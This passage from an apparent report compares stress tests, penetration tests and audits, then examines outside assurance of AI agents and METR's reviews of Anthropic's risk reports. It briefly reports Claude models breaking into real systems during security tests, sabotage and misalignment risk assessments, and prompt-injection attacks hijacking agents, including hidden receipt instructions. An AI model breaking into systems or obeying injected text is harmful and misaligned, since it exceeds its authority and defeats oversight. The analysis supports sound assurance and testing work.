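In a stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession and calculates how much of its capital each large bank would lose. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors suffer any. In the United States, the Federal Reserve runs its own models on detailed data from the banks, and large banks also run their own.

Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily), so its capital ratio is 12%. Its own models project a $4 billion loss in the recession, which would leave the ratio at about 8%. The Federal Reserve's models project a $6 billion loss, which would leave it at about 6%. Both results are above the basic minimum of 4.5%. But since 2020, the fall in a bank's ratio in the Federal Reserve's test has largely determined how much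 extra capital the bank must hold, so the two-point difference could require this bank to hold about $2 billion more.

The Federal Reserve's models have usually projected larger falls in capital than the banks' own models, though not for every bank. That doesn't show whose models are better, because a real recession never follows the stress-test scenario exactly and government action can change the outcome. In April 2020, American unemployment rose above 14%, well beyond the 10% typical of the scenarios, but emergency aid kept loan losses low.

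Other comparisons give more reason to distrust the banks' estimates. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower, using loans the banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks, which made their capital ratios look better.

In Europe, banks run the official stress test with their own models under common rules, and supervisors challenge the results. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compares the 2014 and 2016 tests, separating the effect of new scenarios from the effect of changes to the banks' models. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenarios. Some of these changes may have been real improvements, but the pattern is what one would expect if banks adjusted their models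 to avoid bad results.

A regulator that uses its own models avoids that incentive but can still make mistakes. Before 2008, a federal agency used a stress test to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the agency never updated its model of mortgage defaults while the test was in use, and that it assumed too small a fall in house prices. The test greatly underestimated losses, and the government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

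A central model can also make the banks more alike. In 2013, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned that banks would create a "model monoculture" if they copied the regulator's models to match its results. The banks' and the regulator's estimates would then agree even when both were wrong, like two AI checkers built on the same model. For that reason, the Federal Reserve long kept parts of its models secret. Banks objected that they couldn't challenge or plan for requirements they didn't understand, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models for comment.

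A test scenario can leave out the same risk as the model it is meant to check. The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank had grown too recently to take part in the tests, but even if it had taken part, these scenarios would not have tested it for rising rates.

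An independent model doesn't help if both sides use the same faulty data. In March 2014, the Federal Reserve approved Bank of America's plans to pay more to shareholders after a stress test. A month later, the bank discovered that it had overstated its capital by about $4 billion, and the Federal Reserve made it suspend the plans and resubmit them. A regulator that recalculated all of the dispute agent's refunds from the provider's own logs would have the same problem if the logs were wrong.

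The Federal Reserve's test combines many smaller models, such as one for credit cards and another for mortgages. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Reserve managed the risks of each model but had not applied the same principles to the combined system. The Federal Reserve therefore didn't know how errors in the separate models might add up in the final result.

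### Attacks on live systems

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain large banks and other financial companies, chosen by their supervisors, to let testers attack their live systems. These threat-led penetration tests normally take place at least every three years.

A small control team inside the bank organises the test and can stop it, but the staff who defend the bank's systems don't know about it. Specialists first study which attackers are likely to target the bank and what methods they use. The testers then try those methods for at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, testers and defenders review the attacks together, and the bank plans its repairs. Finally, the supervisor attests that the test followed the rules, even if the bank's defences failed.

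The largest banks have to use outside testers. Others may use their own staff if the supervisor agrees, but they must bring in outsiders for every third test.

DORA extends the tests to suppliers. If a supplier's service supports an important function and falls within the test, the bank has to arrange the supplier's participation and remains responsible for the result. Contracts for such functions must require the supplier to cooperate and give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the supplier. American banks say they often can't negotiate these rights.

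Testing one bank's supplier with a live attack could harm the supplier's other customers. DORA therefore allows a pooled test, in which several financial companies share one test of a supplier. The supplier hires the outside tester, and one of the financial companies directs the work. If 20 banks used the hosting company in the dispute agent's chain, it could go through one test instead of 20. A pooled test would cover what the banks share, but each bank would still have to test its own connections, permissions and instructions.

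These tests concern resistance to attack, so they wouldn't measure how often the agent misreads an honest customer's complaint. Three years between tests is also a long time for AI. The study of 189 endpoints found an average of 0.86 changes a year, and at that rate a hosted model would have about a 92% chance of changing at least once between tests. Some participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's meeting considered DORA too prescriptive, especially about subcontractors, and preferred the American approach.

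### The power to demand access

DORA also puts critical suppliers under direct oversight. The EU's financial supervisors choose these suppliers by criteria such as how many financial companies depend on them and how hard they would be to replace. In November 2025, the supervisors named 19 suppliers. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all host AI models, but no company that mainly makes such models.

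A lead overseer can demand documents from these suppliers, inspect their premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or access, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a supplier with €3.65 billion in annual turnover, that is up to €100,000 a day, or about €18 million over six months. This is about half a percent of a year's turnover, so a supplier might prefer to pay. The overseer can't fine a supplier for rejecting its recommendations, but it can publicise the refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the service.

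American supervisors have a similar power under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them examine companies that provide certain services to banks. The industry groups say this power is hard to use on AI suppliers because there are too few examiners, it is unclear which companies the law covers, and rules written for banks are difficult to apply to a large technology company. They consider many of these obstacles a matter of priorities, since there are few relevant cloud and model companies and supervisors have far more bargaining power than any of the more than 4,000 banks that now have to question suppliers themselves.

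The groups suggest that banks report suppliers that withhold necessary information, so that supervisors can see patterns and decide which suppliers to examine first. They do not recommend using the law immediately. A credible threat of examination might be enough to make suppliers more cooperative.

No AI supervisor has comparable power to follow a product from the company using it through every supplier. The dispute agent is partly an exception because its customer is a bank. If it supported an important function at a European bank, the supervisor could inspect the provider under the contract terms that DORA requires, and could reach the hosting company directly if it was one of the 19. If the provider sold the same agent to an online shop, an outside tester would have to ask each company involved for permission.

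## Is an outside tester more trustworthy than the provider?

An outside laboratory needs permission from several companies to test the dispute agent, and starts out knowing less about it than the provider does. People who still favour outside testing usually give four reasons: the provider gains from a good result, no single owner sees the whole chain, buyers need results they can compare, and outsiders overlook different problems than the provider does. Only some of these reasons require a separate organisation; a separate team or a shared method would be enough to address the others.

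### What each argument requires

A provider loses sales if it finds that its agent mishandles 4% of disputes instead of the promised 2%, so it has a reason to drop awkward test cases or count doubtful outcomes as successes. A separate team inside the company solves part of this problem, because the programmers no longer grade their own work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite some evidence from a credit rating agency in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

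A provider can separate its testers from its developers, but both teams still work for managers who want the product to sell. JPMorgan's model reviewers and the Boeing staff to whom the FAA delegated certification work were separate teams within their companies. A tester can be free of the company's interest only if it belongs to a separate organisation and its income doesn't depend on the result.

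An outside tester at first sees even less of the chain than the provider does, so the argument about seeing the whole chain is weaker than it looks. But the components' owners may be more willing to give an outsider access. The model company might refuse to show its logs to the provider, which could use them to bargain over the price, but show them to a laboratory that publishes only its conclusions. No team inside the provider, however independent, could promise to keep the logs outside the company.

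To get comparable results, buyers need a common method more than they need outside testers. If every provider ran the same disputes, counted failures in the same way and published every run, the bank could compare their agents, although somebody would have to check that the providers followed the rules. Hiring ten laboratories would not help if each used a different method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can assess the most capable models rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

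In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI and nobody has a settled method for measuring that risk. Her objection has much less force for the dispute agent, because a tester can check whether it mishandles at most 2% of a stated mix of disputes.

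A second tester is useful if its blind spots differ from the first tester's, whether or not it works for the provider. A second team at the provider could use other test cases and another model, but it would probably share its employer's tools and ideas about what can go wrong. Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose a mistake, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In July 2026 the company reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of them. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

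The same incidents are also a reason to doubt outside testers. All four happened in tests that one outside partner had built, in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet. If a company gets all its tests from one outsider, that outsider's mistakes can affect every test.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside assessors. In *confirmation*, they check whether the developer ran its tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions. In *robustness* work, they test the same claims with their own methods. In *supplementation*, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For the dispute agent, confirmation might mean rerunning the provider's 590 disputes. This could reveal a scoring error, but it would miss failures on any kind of dispute the provider had left out, so robustness work with new disputes would be a better check. Supplementation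 does little to make the provider's claim more credible, because the assessors are helping the provider do its own testing.

The Forum also says that outside assessments complement internal work without replacing it, and that developers may choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. The first point is reasonable, since internal teams know their systems best. The second suits the Forum's members because it lets them control their own assessments.

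### Who pays the tester

An outside tester may be worth little when the company it judges can take its business elsewhere, as happened with credit rating agencies. Before 2008, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose which agencies would rate them and paid the fees. The agencies were separate companies with plenty of expertise, yet 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

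Fees were one cause, but the agencies also underestimated how many mortgages would default together if house prices fell across the whole country, a common-cause failure that an honest agency could have missed too. Strobl and Xia provide better evidence about fees. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

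These comparisons can't rule out other differences between the agencies. A randomised trial can rule them out much more convincingly, and Duflo and colleagues ran one with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water.

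The scheme already had safeguards, but they did not work well. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could remove an auditor who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than a proper one typically cost, and some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

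The trial covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement, which lasted two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that affect the auditor | An unannounced check of 20% of readings |
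| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |
| False reports that a reading met the standard | 29% | About 6% |

Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated the auditor's measurements at the same places with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the trial, they also took measurements at a sample of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

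Ordinary auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between readings). Many were just under the legal limit, presumably because such readings attract less attention than unusually good ones. Auditors in the reformed group reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than at the others. The dirtiest plants improved most. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

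In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. These firms reported more truthfully when the plant they audited hadn't chosen and paid them, so the reform didn't work by finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor can easily take a higher fee and not do the work. Without random assignment, plants can still look for a lenient auditor, even if audits are checked. Auditors who are randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs have a reason to invent the readings. The result comes from one kind of audit in one state, and a pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about a customer's complaint.

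Even so, the bank and other buyers could copy much of the design. They could fund a pool that pays a randomly assigned laboratory a flat fee to test each provider, and a second laboratory could repeat a fifth of the test. At the earlier price of $4 a dispute, testing 590 disputes would cost $2,360 and the repeats about $470. The second laboratory should grade the original recordings as well as rerun the disputes, because two runs of the same dispute can differ.

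### The implants that kept their certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Under European law, it needed a certificate from an approved private body to sell them. It chose and paid a German one, TÜV Rheinland, which examined the design documents and the company's quality system.

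TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP staff hid the evidence before inspections. The inspectors didn't test finished implants or examine the company's purchase records, which might have revealed how little approved gel it was buying. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons had reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

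TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. European rules adopted that year require unannounced visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years.

Anyone who tests the dispute agent by appointment could make the same mistake. The laboratory might examine an excellent configuration that the provider prepared for the test, while customers use another one. It could test the agent customers actually use by opening an ordinary customer account without telling the provider, or by checking a random sample of disputes that the bank has already closed.

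### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the nearest AI equivalent to an outside audit of a company's own safety claims. In 2025, Anthropic answered questions in writing, let METR interview key employees, and gave it an unredacted report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR also saw a review of the report by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so both a separate internal team and an outside organisation checked it.

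Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about the danger that its models will act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

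In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

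The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement. The risk may stay low when a more capable model arrives if the safeguards are what keep it low, but the conclusion may not hold for the next release if the risk is low only because current models can't yet do much harm. A certificate that recorded only "METR agrees" would have left out this difference.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

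Outsiders who see more than the public can also correct the impression a public report gives. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic wrote in its public report in August 2026 that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

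According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers. The public therefore can't check that evidence, though METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered. Readers now have to rely on METR's account of the unpublished evidence instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is independent.

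Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify many of METR's reviewers under the rules for accountants. In his view, METR also has too few staff. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

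The reviews partly answer this, since a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have called its evidence inadequate. But Gyges's point about authority still holds. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review of misalignment risk or remove any passage from it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither, and that its comments led only to minor changes. A reader can't tell whether a harsher review would also have been published.

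The terms have since improved. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun to receive nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. This access answers much of the objection that outsiders know less than insiders, but it strengthens the objection that they are too close to the provider. Some psychologists argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat trial suggests that better incentives can at least reduce the bias. METR still needs Anthropic's consent to do the work, though this dependence differs from that of a pollution auditor who needs next year's fee.

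### Grading an auditor's independence

These cases fit badly with a simple division into independent and dependent auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. Two of them concern who controls the auditor and who could have falsified the evidence:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | How far the evidence can be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The builders review themselves | It is only the AI system's own account |
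| 1 | A second team with the same managers | The system can't alter it, but the provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Nobody can alter it unnoticed once it is recorded, but someone could record something false |
| 3 | An organisation that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | Secure hardware also prevents false records |

The other scale concerns the technical components the auditor shares with the system it audits, which matter when the auditor is itself an AI. An auditor built on the same model gets a 0, however independent its owner is, because it tends to miss the same mistakes. For example, hidden instructions in a receipt that fool the agent may also fool the auditor. A 3 requires a check that uses no trained model, such as ordinary code or a person who works through the dispute again.

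The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Some possible audits of the dispute agent would score as follows:

| Audit | Control | Shared components | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's test team; people recheck disputes using its logs | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory paid by the provider; people recheck disputes using its logs | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The same laboratory, but with an AI auditor built on the agent's model | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
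| Laboratory that a regulator appoints and pays; people recheck disputes using records from secure hardware | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Replacing the provider's team with an outside laboratory leaves the overall grade at 1, because both rely on logs that the provider could edit. The laboratory may still be more willing to report a failure, so a reader should look at all three grades, not just the lowest. METR's October review of misalignment risk would also get no more than 1, since its only evidence was a document Anthropic wrote. Anthropic's report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which might turn up useful criticism but would score 0 on the scale for shared components.

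Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled a conventional internal audit, in which a human team and a second AI agent work from the provider's logs. It detected only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen, and none in half of the classes of fault. The 5.9% depends on two values they chose: 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first agent, and the human team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault. In the model, the audit would miss every fault in half of the classes whatever those values were. Nobody has yet shown that audits with higher grades find more faults in practice, and a high grade doesn't mean that the auditors asked the right questions.

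### Narrow reports and small companies

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights organisation, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a provider facing complaints about wrong refunds could cite a clean report as proof that it had taken care, even if the test had never covered that kind of refund.

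CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires employers to have some automated hiring tools audited for bias. The law seems to have been too narrow to change much. Employers largely decide whether it covers their tools. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but an outsider couldn't tell which ones.

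Supporters of outside testing can reply that a narrow report is useful if its limits are obvious. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what the auditor left out and why. In their example, a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. The records of those pages could have been genuine and still misled anyone who assumed they covered the whole page.

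Cost is harder to solve, because a small provider needs as many test disputes as a large one to support the same claim. Suppose a full outside test costs $50,000, most of it for building a safe copy of the agent and negotiating access. That is 0.05% of sales for a provider that sells $100 million a year and 10% for one that sells $500,000. Requiring every provider to be tested could therefore drive out small companies and leave the bank with fewer suppliers.

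A levy proportional to sales would spread the cost more fairly, and the tester's fee would not depend on the result. The Gujarat trial doesn't show how to fund such a pool permanently, since the researchers raised the money for it. Another option is to accept small providers' own declarations and test a random fifth of them each year, which would cut the average cost from $50,000 to $10,000. If a false declaration earns a provider $100,000 a year and the chance of a test is one in five, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000 to make lying unprofitable. A small company might not have that much money, so the threat of losing the right to sell the product would probably work better than a fine.

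## What do today's AI testing schemes cover?

At the end of 2026, the bank could ask the dispute agent's provider for several kinds of outside assurance, but most would concern the language model or its developer. Few schemes test finished products. The schemes differ in what access testers get, who pays them, how often they retest, and whether they examine components that other companies own.

### Tests of models

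In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, giving the government access to major new models before and after release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 adds classified benchmarks for AI models, according to a machine-written summary in the AI policy database AGORA (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order is mostly about cyber defence, so the benchmarks probably measure whether a model can break into computers. They are unlikely to show whether it reads a refund policy correctly, and the bank couldn't see classified results anyway.

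Government testers sometimes test more than the model. In 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack, because the attack also relied on flaws in the surrounding software.

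The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, so if OpenAI built an agent on its own model, the Commission could examine the agent as a product. The bank's agent runs on another company's model, so the Commission could use these powers only on the model.

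A European code of practice from 2025 asks developers of the most capable models to bring in independent evaluators. Developers don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find anyone qualified. Signing the code is voluntary.

### Audits of companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

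1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

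The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord leaves open the possibility of later laws, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs the audit firm Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict rules about who may provide it, but her objection is sound. A developer could satisfy the accord with an auditor it chose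 and paid, the same arrangement that produced many false pollution readings in Gujarat.

The British government had tried to answer this question a year earlier, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). It considered certifying assessment methods and accrediting the firms that use them, but judged both premature without agreed standards. It preferred to start with professional certification for individual assessors, and planned a consortium to work on a code of ethics, the skills assessors need, and the information they should get from developers. It also announced an £11 million innovation fund. The roadmap does not require anyone to have a product tested.

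The most detailed proposal for company audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, heads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and the contributors include staff of METR and of AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. They want outsiders to check the safety and security claims of developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

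- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, including errors that harm users
- theft of models or user data
- social effects, such as addiction to AI

The auditors would examine the whole company, because even a model that is never released can cause harm. They would need access to staff, the model's internals, training processes, governance records and records of how the company uses its computing power. Some auditors might read sensitive material only on the company's premises, to protect secrets.

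The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
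| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Under the proposal, each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold, much like the bank's conditional certificate. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and use automatic monitoring for whatever changes daily.

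The proposal would also make auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body modelled on the American regulator of company auditors would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The proposal does not settle who should pay for audits, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

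### American laws and bills

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers US state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. It notes that calls for independent assessment are growing, but that tests that measure what assessors intend are still very hard to build, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Recent laws and bills differ widely in what they mean by an outside assessment.

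| Measure | What it covers | Outsiders' role |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | Large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, but need not hire any |
| Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in 2025 | Whether a large developer follows its own safety plan | A yearly audit |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | AI models and applications | Private bodies approved by the state would certify them |
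| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in 2025 | Advanced models | The Department of Energy would run a compulsory testing programme |
| VET AI Act, first introduced in Congress in 2024 | AI systems generally | NIST would write voluntary guidelines for assessors |

Of these schemes, only SB 813 and the VET AI Act could plausibly cover a product like the dispute agent. The others apply to a few large developers.

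SB 53 does not require third-party assessment. A developer that used no outside assessors could comply by disclosing that. The Michigan bill goes further, but its auditor would compare the developer's conduct with the developer's own plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass easily.

The federal government also opposes state schemes. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump signed an order in December 2025 to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with differing state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the government can challenge one in court or ask Congress to override it. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

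### Tests of finished products

The AI Act's conformity assessment covers the whole high-risk system, including bought-in components. The provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it set in advance, and document which pre-trained models and tools it took from other companies and how it integrated them. This comes close to testing the whole chain, but for most stand-alone high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself. The Act requires an outside certifier mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed one under other laws.

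A third-party certificate for a stand-alone system can last up to four years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned for the change and documented it in the first assessment. These duties start in December 2027, and the dispute agent probably isn't a high-risk system.

Singapore has done more than most governments to test products in use. In 2025, its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI. The participants concluded that testers should choose risks specific to the application, expect to create their own test data, and check the steps inside the application as well as its final answers. They also advised caution in using language models as judges. The pilot led to a permanent testing programme that also accepts AI agents. Singapore's AI safety institute has since published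 the guide to testing whole systems that an outside laboratory could use for the dispute agent. Participation in the programme is voluntary, and it issues no certificate that the bank could demand.

AIUC-1, a private certificate, is the closest match for the dispute agent. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched it in 2025. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check the controls of the company seeking certification, and AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, according to its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. One auditor, the British certifier BSI, assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

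Under the standard, outsiders test the agent at least every three months. They try to manipulate it with hostile inputs and look for harmful answers, invented facts, answers outside its purpose, and tool use that exceeds its authority. The company can add risks specific to its product to the tests.

AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The company must show that the agent can use only approved tools, that the size or number of transactions is limited, and that every tool call is recorded. A tester then tries to make the agent break these limits. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional. This would be a good test of the dispute agent's refund limit in the provider's code.

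In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced what they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests. Desai calls it promising, though her firm was the first auditor AIUC accredited.

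Some financial companies already hold the certificate. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that one of its agent platforms had earned it after more than 900 technical tests. BlackLine, which sells software for companies' finance departments, followed in November, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

Despite their number, KPMG's tests don't measure how often the platform fails in ordinary use, because they included attempts to trick it, questions in high-risk subjects and checks for invented facts. If KPMG had instead drawn 900 tasks at random from real use and seen no failures, it could have claimed a failure rate below about 0.33%.

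In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser raises three concerns about the scheme. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. His main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares this with the credit rating agencies before 2008.

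AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes losses. This is an advantage over an ordinary auditor, but it applies only to losses that the policies cover and that somebody claims. A customer who gets $38 instead of $40 may never notice, so an insurer could profit from insuring an agent that makes this mistake every day.

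AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification shows that an agent meets set criteria, but that a bank still has to assess the agent as configured in its own systems. It also warned that relying on a few testing firms or methods could create "correlated false confidence".

### Which components each scheme reaches

The table compares the main schemes. "Suppliers' components" means components that belong to companies other than the one under assessment.

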